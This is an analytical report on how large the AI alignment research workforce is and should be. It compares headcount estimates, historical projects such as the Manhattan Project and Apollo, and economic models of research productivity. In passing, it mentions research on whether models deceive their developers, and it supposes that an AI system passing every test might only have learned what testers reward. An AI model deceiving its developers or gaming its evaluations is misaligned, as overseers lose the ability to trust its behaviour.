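# How many researchers AI alignment needs, and how a research field should divide work between theorists and engineers

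## What is being counted, and how many people work on alignment now

AI alignment is research aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system, a neural network, on large amounts of data and then adjust it, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This can leave a gap between what the developers wanted and what the system does, because raters reward what looks right to them and judge less reliably as tasks get harder. Alignment researchers study how such gaps arise, how to detect them and how to close them. Many expect the problem to get worse as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them.

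Alignment researchers work at AI companies, non-profit institutes, universities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Most headcounts include them in the wider field of AI safety, which also covers protection against misuse, the measurement of dangerous capabilities, and policy.

Opinions on how many people alignment needs range from a few dozen exceptional thinkers, through a few thousand researchers, to a workforce the size of the Apollo program's. People also disagree about how many of them should produce new ideas and how many should build and run experiments. The two questions are hard to separate, because a thousand more programmers could add a great deal if the field already has more good ideas than anyone has time to test, but will add little if progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

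In this report, a *theorist* is anyone whose main contribution is new research directions, concepts or explanations, whether or not they do mathematics. An *engineer* is anyone whose main contribution is building the software and running the experiments that research depends on. Many people do both, and their label depends on which contribution matters more in their work. The *bottleneck* is the input that would speed up progress most if the field had slightly more of it, given the current supply of the other inputs. The bottleneck can change. If a field hires enough engineers, for example, its bottleneck may become ideas or computing power. Headcounts are in *full-time equivalents* (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount of work split among several part-time researchers.

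### How McAleese built his counts

The most detailed public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. It updates his 2022 count. McAleese listed organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, and recorded when each one started. He estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, settling on what he calls an "intuitive guess". He then added up the staff of the active organisations for every year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals.

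He had estimated about 300 technical FTEs and 100 non-technical ones for 2022. His first version of the 2025 count gave 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations, but a reader noticed that it listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The corrected version has 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations, plus about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of roughly 1,100.

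An exponential curve fitted the technical totals best, with growth of 21% a year, or a doubling about every three and a half years. McAleese's older model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth below the corrected figure.

The 21% annual growth rate is less reliable than the total of 604 because of how McAleese estimated staff numbers for past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he instead gave every organisation its present staff for every year since it opened, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The field also nearly doubles in 2016, from 56 FTEs to 108, because OpenAI and four academic or non-profit groups enter that year at their 2025 size. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such work, compared with the 50 or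 so in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overcounting the early years lowers the estimated growth rate, so the true rate is probably above 21%. His totals of 300 in 2022 and 604 in 2025 imply about 26% a year.

That comparison is also flawed, because the two lists cover different kinds of people. The 2022 point estimate was 277, with a range from 99 to 558, and 80 of the 277 were independent researchers, students and participants in training programs whom McAleese had picked by hand from another forum. The 2025 list has no such group, apart from a couple of individuals listed separately. Counting only staff at organisations, the total therefore tripled, from about 200 to 604. But part of that rise comes from groups that McAleese had overlooked the first time. For example, his 2022 list omitted the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which he dates to 2018 and credits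 with 20 people.

### Who is missing from the list

In a comment under the post, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Such a count can miss a professor whose students work on making language models robust or honest, because neither she nor her department may use the label. The researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do use the label. The technical list has one Chinese entry, a 10-person group at Peking University. He added that CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, whereas McAleese had listed 10. McAleese accepted the general point and said he might add a category for people outside the listed organisations.

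Other entries count too many people. The non-technical count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work bears on the risks from advanced AI. The technical count includes 20 people at MATS, a program that trains researchers, and not all of them do research themselves.

Another reader tried to estimate the net error. McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, as he found people who had already been in the field for some time. The reader argued that if the same holds for the present, the true number is 50 to 100% higher than the count, which would put the 2025 total between 900 and 1,200. The data behind this argument are weak. As McAleese replied, much of the increase came from his new rule for past years, and only part of it from newly found organisations. An undercount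 still seems likely, because the method cannot reach many academics.

The uncertainty is greatest at the large AI companies, where safety researchers sit among thousands of other staff and no public page lists them. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces its output. He inferred their size from the research they publish. Several of his guesses can be set beside other figures:

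| Organisation | McAleese, 2022 (range) | McAleese, 2025 | Another figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | 119 (Glass.ai, 2026, wider definition) |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | "40+" (a reader, 2025) |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | none |
| CHAI | 25 (5–50) | 10 | about 18 (a member, 2025) |

The three companies together account for 85 of the 604 technical FTEs in the 2025 count. If each actually had three times as many, the total would rise by 170, which is more than the combined staff of the three largest entries on the list.

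### Counts from 2026

By spring 2026 nobody had published a new census of the whole field. In March, Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gave a count of safety staff at four leading companies. The companies had declined to give her staffing figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports for people doing safety work. According to the full column, republished in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 such people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and estimated the companies' total workforce at more than 11,000.

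Glass.ai used a much broader category than McAleese had. It looked for people who keep AI systems secure or protect users' mental health as well as those who work on alignment, and it included bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. But a search of public profiles will miss people who do not describe their work publicly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the figures were too low, and all again declined to supply their own. Anthropic objected that it spreads safety work across its main teams and that 119 materially understated the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without a figure or a definition from the company.

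Replacing McAleese's 85 with the Glass.ai figure would raise his technical total from 604 to about 890, though some of the added people do not do alignment research under any definition. Applying a year's growth of 21 to 26% to the 604 gives 730 to 760 for autumn 2026. If the true number is 50 to 100% higher than the count, the range becomes 1,100 to 1,500. A reasonable working figure for technical AI safety is about 1,000 people, and anything from 700 to 1,500 is defensible.

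Fewer people work on alignment itself. McAleese gives each organisation one category, and four of his categories fall mostly outside alignment as defined here. These are evaluations, which test what AI systems can do (100 FTEs), AI security (21), control, which develops safeguards that should hold even if a system is misaligned (11), and forecasting (5). Removing them reduces the total from 604 to 467 FTEs, a little over three-quarters of the original. This cut is crude because it excludes Apollo Research, which McAleese lists under evaluations but which tests whether models deceive their developers. Most people would call that alignment research. Applying the same proportion to the 2026 range gives roughly 550 to 1,200 people.

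### The ratio to other AI researchers

For several years the best-known figure in this debate was a ratio of roughly 1 safety researcher to 300 machine learning researchers, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, calculated in 2023. He compared McAleese's figure of 300 safety researchers with a guess of at least 100,000 researchers in machine learning as a whole. He based that guess on attendance at a single conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, which drew 30,000 people in 2021. He wanted to correct the impression that plenty of people were already working on the problem, and noted that only about seven of the roughly 400 people at OpenAI were on its team for aligning systems more capable than humans.

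Even then the denominator was disputable. Most people who attend a machine-learning conference apply existing methods to medical images, traffic or advertising, and do nothing to bring more powerful general systems closer. McAleese had argued in 2022 that the comparison should include only researchers who advance the state of the art. That would make the denominator far smaller, though almost certainly still larger than the number of people working on safety.

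Staffing at the leading companies is now the more informative comparison, because those companies build the systems that alignment researchers worry about most. The 373 people in Mint are about 3.4% of the four companies' employees, or one in thirty. This can't be read as an improvement on the earlier 1 in 300, because the two ratios measure different things. The newer ratio includes security staff and temporary fellows among the 373, and salespeople, lawyers and recruiters among the employees. A ratio of alignment researchers to other researchers at the same companies would be more useful than either, but the companies have not released the figures for it.

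Whether the gap is closing is also unclear. One of McAleese's readers compared his 21% with other data and inferred that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, safety research is falling behind capabilities research even as it doubles in size. But the 21% is probably too low, for the reasons above, so the true difference may be small.

### What the counts reveal about the mix

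Headcounts are a much poorer guide to the split between theorists and engineers. McAleese sorted organisations by topic and did not record what individual people do. For example, he put all 40 of the Anthropic researchers he counted under interpretability, although the company's safety teams also work on many other topics. Interpretability accounts for 122 of his 604 technical FTEs, about a fifth, and Anthropic accounts for about a third of those 122.

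The groups that McAleese labels as theoretical are tiny by comparison, with 12 people in all, or 2% of the total. Eight of them work at three active organisations on agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. The other four are at the Alignment Research Center, which he lists under theoretical AI safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest group on the list, once had 10 people on agent foundations, but McAleese marks that work as closed in 2024 and lists the institute again under advocacy, with five people.

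There are at least twelve theorists in the sense used here. A researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind who decides which experiments a team of ten should run and explains what the results mean is also a theorist, but the list doesn't distinguish her from the engineers who write the code.

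## What the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other large efforts say about numbers

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the research organisation Apollo Research, argued that the number of people working on alignment should grow about a thousandfold. He reasoned that the field needs this growth if alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program employed about 400,000 to land astronauts on the Moon. Hobbhahn estimated that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment, so matching these projects would mean multiplying that number by 260 to 4,000, depending on the project and the starting figure.

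Hobbhahn then worked out how fast the field would have to grow. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had given about 2040 as her median date for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That left some 15 years for three tenfold increases, or one every five years. But Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033, and he wanted the first two increases to come within three to five years so that people would have time to gain experience and take on slow projects. He therefore preferred tenfold growth every two years, which he thought would require many new organisations. He called this part of his argument fairly speculative and acknowledged a bias, because he had just founded an organisation and was urging others to do the same.

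Growth since then has been much closer to the slower schedule. Starting from 300 people in 2023, tenfold growth every five years would give about 1,200 by autumn 2026, and tenfold growth every two years would give about 9,500. The actual number today is probably 700 to 1,500. At 26% growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take 30 years.

### McAleese's smaller projects

McAleese drew a very different number from history. Replying to a reader under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he wrote that it is hard to choose past cases similar enough to AI safety to learn from. The candidates range from Apollo, which involved 400,000 people, to the law of gravitation, which involved only Isaac Newton. McAleese chose four recent technical projects with a specific aim and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

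He got his figures from ChatGPT with web search. The table sets them beside figures that the organisations themselves have given.

| Project | McAleese's figures | The organisations' own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine (2020) | about 2,000 researchers, and 3,000 FTEs in manufacturing and logistics | BioNTech had about 1,300 employees when 2020 began; Pfizer had about 80,000, most of them on other work |
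| Human Genome Project (1990–2003) | about 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres | more than 2,800 researchers share credit for the 2004 paper on the finished sequence |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France (2006–present) | about 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 FTEs in total | the ITER Organization has about 1,000 staff; partner agencies and contractors employ the rest |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and its Large Hadron Collider | about 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators worldwide | about 2,500 staff, and well over 10,000 visiting scientists |

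The sizes are roughly right, but they count different groups of people. The 2,800 people credited with sequencing the human genome include everyone who took part over many years, so fewer were at work at any one time. McAleese seems to have counted CERN's staff as researchers, but CERN classes only a few per cent of its employees as research physicists. Most of the others are engineers, technicians and administrators, and most of the physicists who analyse the collisions work for universities elsewhere.

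The vaccine is the hardest case to check because the count depends on which Pfizer employees one includes. A count for 2020 also leaves out people whose earlier work made such a fast project possible, including Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman. In 2005 they showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, so that it provokes a much weaker inflammatory reaction, and BioNTech needed that result before it could begin.

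ITER is not yet an example of a problem that a few thousand people have solved. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they planned to first run the reactor in 2016. A schedule revised in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034. ITER may still succeed, but so far it is better evidence that a few thousand capable people can work on a well-funded problem for two decades without finishing.

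Another of McAleese's readers proposed climate change as a comparison, because so many more people work on it than on AI safety. Someone objected that government counts of "green jobs" are not counts of research jobs. This objection applies even more strongly to the two projects Hobbhahn chose.

### Who worked on the atomic bomb

Hobbhahn's figure of 130,000 is close to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces the workforce month by month, using a once-secret personnel report. The project's contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak in mid-1944. Less than two years earlier, the bomb had existed almost entirely on paper.

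Peak employment is only one way to measure the project's size. Among construction workers at Hanford, in Washington State, turnover averaged 20% a month. Contractors had to keep replacing the people who left, and by the end of 1946 they had made about 610,000 hires. Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, although he may have counted a few twice because they left and came back. One of his readers wanted to include everyone who supplied, housed and fed the workers, and thought that this might bring the total to as much as 10% of the American workforce. The project's size therefore varies several times over depending on who is counted, which affects any comparison with alignment.

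Most of these people were builders. At the peak, about 84,500 worked in construction and 40,500 in operations. They built and ran two enormous sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common form, and Hanford, which made plutonium. The scientists who designed the bombs worked mainly at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, which is barely visible on the employment chart. Wellerstein estimates from the chart that a couple of thousand people worked there at most. That is too low for the whole laboratory, because the chart covers only contractors' employees. It leaves out the soldiers with technical training sent by the Army, 1,800 of whom worked at Los Alamos by August 1945. A fair guess for the total is about 4,000.

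Los Alamos took an equally small share of the money. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time, and $74 million of that, or 4%, went to Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% went to the plants for making bomb material. He concludes that one could describe the bomb as more an industrial production project than a scientific research project.

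Scientists also worked at universities and at a laboratory in Oak Ridge. Los Alamos, the Oak Ridge laboratory and the separate research budget together made up 9% of all spending. If research had the same share of the people, about 11,000 of the 125,000 worked on it. This estimate is rough because a dollar spent on physicists employed a different number of people than a dollar spent on concrete.

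These figures change Hobbhahn's multiple a great deal. Technical AI safety has about 1,000 people today, so it would have to grow fourfold to match Los Alamos and about elevenfold to match the Manhattan Project's entire research staff.

The Soviet bomb is another reason to think the larger total mostly measures manufacturing. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American design, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb would work. If most of the American workforce had been needed to overcome scientific uncertainty, the Soviet Union should have needed far fewer people. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000, which is similar to the American total. Soviet scientists could copy a design, but the country still had to mine uranium and build plants. The estimates are rough, and a government that could force people to work had less reason to keep the workforce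 small, so the comparison supports the point but doesn't prove it.

### What would count as alignment's factories

The project could not have succeeded with its scientists alone. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein makes the same argument about Germany, whose physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but whose government never built the industry to use it.

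The numbers also don't show which workers mattered most. According to the personnel volume of the Manhattan District's official history, which the Army compiled after the war, chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians were fewer than the manual workers but just as hard to find. Many scientists demanded higher salaries than the District considered justified, but it paid them anyway because the project could not succeed without these scientists.

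Alignment needs a large workforce of builders only if it has an equivalent of the Manhattan Project's uranium plants. The closest equivalent is computing power, which researchers need for large experiments. But chip makers and data-centre builders already produce it for commercial reasons, and nobody counts their staff as alignment workers. If we counted alignment workers the way people count Manhattan Project workers, we would include some of those staff, and the present total would be much larger than 1,000.

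Alignment might also need many people for routine checking. If researchers find a reliable way to align AI systems, but it requires people to examine each new system in detail or grade huge numbers of its answers, the work might employ tens of thousands, most of them applying a known method. Hobbhahn's total would be more plausible for that stage than for the search for a method. It would still be a poor guide to how many researchers to hire now, just as the number of workers at Hanford was a poor guide to how many physicists Los Alamos needed.

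### Apollo's contractors

The figure of 400,000 for Apollo is also too broad, but for a different reason. It comes from NASA's total employment in the mid-1960s, which included people working on weather satellites and planetary probes, although Apollo was by far the largest program. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while contractors' staff grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, so only about one person in eleven worked for NASA itself.

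Contractors did much of the design work for Apollo, so the division between NASA's 36,000 staff and its contractors was not a division between thinkers and builders. Engineers at the aircraft company Grumman designed the lunar lander, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the computer that guided the spacecraft. A useful comparison with alignment has to look at particular teams instead of at who paid them.

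MIT's Apollo software team is one of the better comparisons for alignment, because it had to make a machine do what its designers intended in conditions they could not fully reproduce on the ground. The team had about 350 people at its largest and spent about 1,400 person-years on the work. Its programmers had a great advantage over alignment researchers, because they wrote every instruction themselves and could read the program when it went wrong. If lacking that advantage makes alignment ten times harder, multiplying the team's peak size by ten gives 3,500 people, which is close to McAleese's conclusion and far below 400,000.

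### Six theorists and thousands of experimenters

Ideas and engineering are easier to tell apart in the search for the Higgs boson than in either of Hobbhahn's projects. In 1964 six physicists, in three groups, published short papers proposing that a field fills all of space and that some elementary particles gain mass by interacting with it. François Englert and Robert Brout worked in Brussels, Peter Higgs in Edinburgh, and Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble in London. Higgs pointed out that the idea implied a new particle.

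Over the next decade, other theorists developed this idea into a theory that experiments could test. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam used it to unite electromagnetism with the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman showed that the resulting theory gave usable predictions. By the mid-1970s physicists could calculate how the particle would decay at a given mass, but not the mass itself, so experimenters had to search a wide range of masses.

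That search required machines that nobody could have built in 1964. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. In July 2012 two teams, ATLAS and CMS, each announced that they had found a new particle with the expected behaviour. Their papers listed about 3,000 authors each, not including many of the engineers and technicians who built the accelerator.

Six theorists and 6,000 experimenters make a ratio of one to a thousand, but it would be a mistake to staff a research field that way, because the six are only the theorists who turned out to be right. A fair count would also include the many others who spent the same decades predicting particles that the collider has not found, since nobody could have picked out the six in 1964.

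The two kinds of work also came decades apart. Another thousand engineers would have done little for the search in 1964, because theorists had not yet worked out what to look for. By 2000 the theory was ready and physicists were waiting for a powerful enough machine, so the search needed a larger share of engineers.

People who disagree about the workforce alignment needs often disagree about which of these stages the field has reached. The analogy cannot settle this, but it suggests a test: whether experimenters can already name a measurement that would show they had succeeded.

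### Problems that one person solved

Newton, at the other end of McAleese's range, counts as one researcher, but he relied on other people's work. He did the theoretical work largely alone, building his theory of gravitation partly on Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler had worked those out from measurements that the astronomer Tycho Brahe and his assistants had made over decades.

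Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than three centuries, is a more recent example. Wiles worked on it mostly alone and in secret from 1986 until he announced a proof in 1993. A colleague checking the manuscript then found a gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Wiles too relied on earlier results, including Ken Ribet's proof linking Fermat's problem to a question in modern mathematics.

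A hundred assistants would probably not have helped Andrew Wiles prove Fermat's Last Theorem much faster. He had to keep a long argument in his head, and could not have handed out parts of it before he knew what they were. He also had an exact statement to prove, and specialists could check his proof by reading it.

Some theoretical work on alignment is similar, and a small group might make an important advance in it. But even a perfect proof about an idealised AI system would not show whether the result applied to a real neural network. Finding out would take engineers and experiments, as confirming the Higgs boson did.

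### Why famous successes mislead

All these cases come from a biased sample, because people mostly remember large projects that succeeded. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes the American bomb project as the only one that succeeded during the war. France had done important early research before Germany occupied it in 1940. Britain made major theoretical contributions but lacked the resources for a full program while fighting for survival. The French and British cases favour Hobbhahn's side, since the efforts without industrial resources failed.

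Size did not guarantee success either. The Soviet Union ran a very large program to land people on the Moon, but all four test launches of its N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. In 1993, after spending about $2 billion, the United States Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that might have found the Higgs boson years before CERN did. Anyone who considers only Apollo, the atomic bomb and the human genome will overestimate what a large workforce can achieve.

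Those successes also had unusually clear goals. Apollo had to put a person on the Moon and bring him home. The Human Genome Project had to read about three billion chemical letters to an agreed accuracy. A clear goal lets managers divide a project into parts, assign thousands of people to them and find out quickly when a part has failed.

The Manhattan Project depended on such feedback in 1944. Los Alamos had been designing a plutonium bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In April the physicist Emilio Segrè tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split on their own too often, so this bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium had reacted. By August Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. The new design worked in its first full test, in July 1945.

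Alignment researchers rarely get a result as clear as Segrè's. If an AI system behaves well in every test, it may have the goals its developers intended, or it may only have learned what the testers reward. A large workforce could run many more tests and still be unable to tell which is true. This weakens the comparison with Apollo and with McAleese's smaller projects, since the genome and vaccine projects also had agreed measures of success.

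Another problem with using headcount to measure difficulty is that a project's size also depends on its method and deadline. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium in three ways at once because its leaders were in a hurry and did not know which would work. They abandoned a fourth method, the centrifuge, in 1942. After the war, Soviet engineers built working centrifuges, which were far cheaper to run than the American plants. With a better method or more time, the Manhattan Project would have needed fewer people to build the same bomb.

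### The cost of guessing too low

One of McAleese's readers accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought it much worse to have too few than too many. Hiring too many wastes money and some careers, but if the field hires too few and alignment fails, the damage could be enormous and permanent. A cautious planner should therefore aim above the best estimate of how many people are needed.

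The Manhattan Project benefited from spare capacity in the first reactor at Hanford. Its scientists designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. George Graves, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, added 504 more, which the scientists considered a waste of time and money. When operators started the reactor in September 1944, it shut itself down within hours because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Filling all 2,004 tubes supplied enough extra power to overcome the problem. Without the extra tubes, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor or find some other remedy during the war.

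Hobbhahn made a related argument about timing. Some people prefer to save money until AI systems are closer to being dangerous, when researchers will know better what to study. He replied that even if most of the field's budget is spent in the final year, there must be trained people to spend it on. He also thought the field would lose little when organisations failed, since many of the people who joined them would otherwise not have worked on AI safety.

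How far to overshoot depends partly on cost. Hobbhahn suggested funding new groups at $100,000 to $300,000 per person per year, including salary, computing and office space. At that rate, 11,000 researchers, the rough estimate for the Manhattan Project's research staff, would cost $1.1 billion to $3.3 billion a year. A workforce of 300,000, a thousand times the 300 people of 2022, would cost $30 billion to $90 billion a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more, so both ranges are probably too low.

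Besides costing money, hiring too many people takes up experienced researchers' time, and some safety work also helps companies build more powerful AI, as Hobbhahn acknowledged. These drawbacks are modest for the first few thousand people and much larger for the next hundred thousand. The danger of having too few researchers is therefore a good reason to aim for 10,000 when the best guess is 4,000, but not to aim for 300,000, unless aligning AI systems turns out to need a large workforce for routine checking.

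## How much progress additional researchers bring

Hobbhahn wanted a thousand times as many alignment researchers, while McAleese thought a few thousand people could make progress. Comparing such targets requires some idea of how much faster research goes when more people do it. Economists who study growth usually start from a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = c·L^λ·A^φ

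L is the number of researchers, and A is the stock of existing knowledge. The constant c covers everything else that affects the pace of research, such as equipment. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and if λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones.

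Suppose alignment grew from 600 researchers, roughly McAleese's count for 2025, to 6,000. If nothing else changed, the pace of progress would rise by a factor of 10^λ, because c and A^φ would stay the same.

| λ | Pace with 6,000 researchers, compared with 600 | Time 6,000 would take on a problem that takes 600 researchers 50 years | Growth in numbers that makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
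| 1 | 10 times | 5 years | 10-fold |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 9 years | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 16 years | 100-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 32 years | 100,000-fold |

The times in the third column do not depend on φ, provided each group stays the same size throughout. Both groups start with the same knowledge and have to reach the same goal, and at every level of knowledge in between, the larger group progresses 10^λ times as fast. If alignment gets harder as it advances, the work takes longer, but extra people still shorten it by the same proportion.

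Each new group of researchers also adds less than the one before. At a λ of 0.5, going from 600 people to 1,200 raises the pace by 41%. Going from 5,400 to 6,000 adds only 16% of the pace at 600 people, although it costs just as much in salaries.

### What economists have measured

The best-known evidence on research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which estimates how many researchers American research spending could hire by dividing it by the wages of highly educated workers. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Productivity growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41.

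Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in narrower fields. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start. In research on crop yields, the growth rate per researcher fell by about 5% a year. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they examined.

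The later researchers may still have achieved a lot. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, objects to using steady percentage growth as the baseline. The density of transistors on chips had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add some 32 million times as much density as the first. If 18 times as many people can do that, each of them adds more than a million times as much density as a researcher did in 1971. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on how one measures knowledge. Alignment has no agreed measure, so nobody can yet say whether its ideas are getting harder to find.

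The long-run figures also mix crowding among people who work at the same time (λ) with the growing difficulty of later discoveries (φ). Separate estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, along with some sign that journals had favoured certain results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour, so 0.2 may be too low for a question about headcount.

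Other economists assume a value. Bloom and colleagues used 1 and checked their results with 0.75, noting that there was no consensus. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how much AI could speed up technological progress, takes its 0.75 from them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.14 for research on computer hardware but allows values from 0.0625 to 1. Across that range, ten times the investment could make hardware research anywhere from 15% faster to ten times as fast.

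In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's formula to Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. They got a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The estimate was so imprecise because research effort and productivity had both risen steadily, which left 67 years of data with about as much information on λ as three independent observations. A high λ with fast-growing research difficulty fits such data about as well as a low λ with slow-growing difficulty.

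Their clearest result comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep detailed records. They estimated a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But they measured effort by the number of tests the project completed each day, not by the number of people working on it. The result is therefore closer to an estimate of how much additional experiments speed up progress. At this value, ten times as many experiments would make progress about 2.5 times as fast.

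Erdil and colleagues also studied four other areas of software, including computer vision, and this time they counted the people who had published papers. Their central estimates were all above 1, but the range for computer vision ran from 0.3 to 6. Because they had only one measurement of progress per field, these numbers mostly reflect their starting guess, which was deliberately vague and centred on 1.

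None of this work separates theorists from engineers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply Jones's formula to research on making AI more capable. They ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and by role, researcher or engineer, so that economists can model these groups separately. Without such data, a thousand theorists and a thousand engineers add the same amount to L. They also point out that λ need not be constant, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit what more labour achieves.

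Bloom and colleagues expected researchers to duplicate more work if a country tried to double its research within a year than if it expanded gradually. This is a reason to expect less progress from growing the alignment field tenfold in two years, as Hobbhahn preferred, than from the same growth over ten years.

### Where the extra effort goes

Part of the loss comes from steps that must be done in order. A team can't plan its second experiment properly until it has seen the result of the first, and it can't study how a model behaves after training until training ends. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how such steps limit the speed of a computer with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his formula to people working with AI agents, and it works equally well for a growing research team. If people can share out a fraction p of the work but must do the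 rest in sequence, N times as many people will finish the work 1/((1−p) + p/N) times as fast.

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, ten times as many people would go 5.3 times as fast, which is close to the result for a λ of 0.75. The two formulas diverge as the numbers grow. A thousand times as many people would go 178 times as fast at a constant λ of 0.75, but only 9.9 times as fast under Amdahl's formula, which keeps the speedup below ten for any number of people. A value of λ that fits modest growth could therefore greatly overestimate the speedup from Hobbhahn's thousandfold increase.

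AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that the time experiments take to run would constrain progress even if AI systems supplied abundant labour. But they expected extra labour to get more out of each experiment by improving its design, removing subtle bugs and stopping some runs early. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* distinguishes between soft limits, which would slow runaway progress in automated research, and hard limits, which would prevent it.

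Amdahl's ceiling applies to a fixed piece of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A larger alignment field could likewise pursue more questions at once. This helps much more when the questions are separate than when they all depend on one unsolved problem.

Coordination takes up more of the effort as a group grows. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from the people already doing the work, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. A group of 600 has about 180,000 pairs, and a group of 6,000, ten times as large, has about 18 million,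 or about a hundred times as many.

In practice, researchers in any field organise themselves into teams. If 6,000 researchers formed 600 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talked to people outside their own team, the number of pairs in contact would fall from 18 million to about 207,000. Brooks was also describing a single product whose parts had to fit together by a deadline. Most alignment projects don't have to fit together, so his law applies much more to a large team building one research tool than to the field as a whole.

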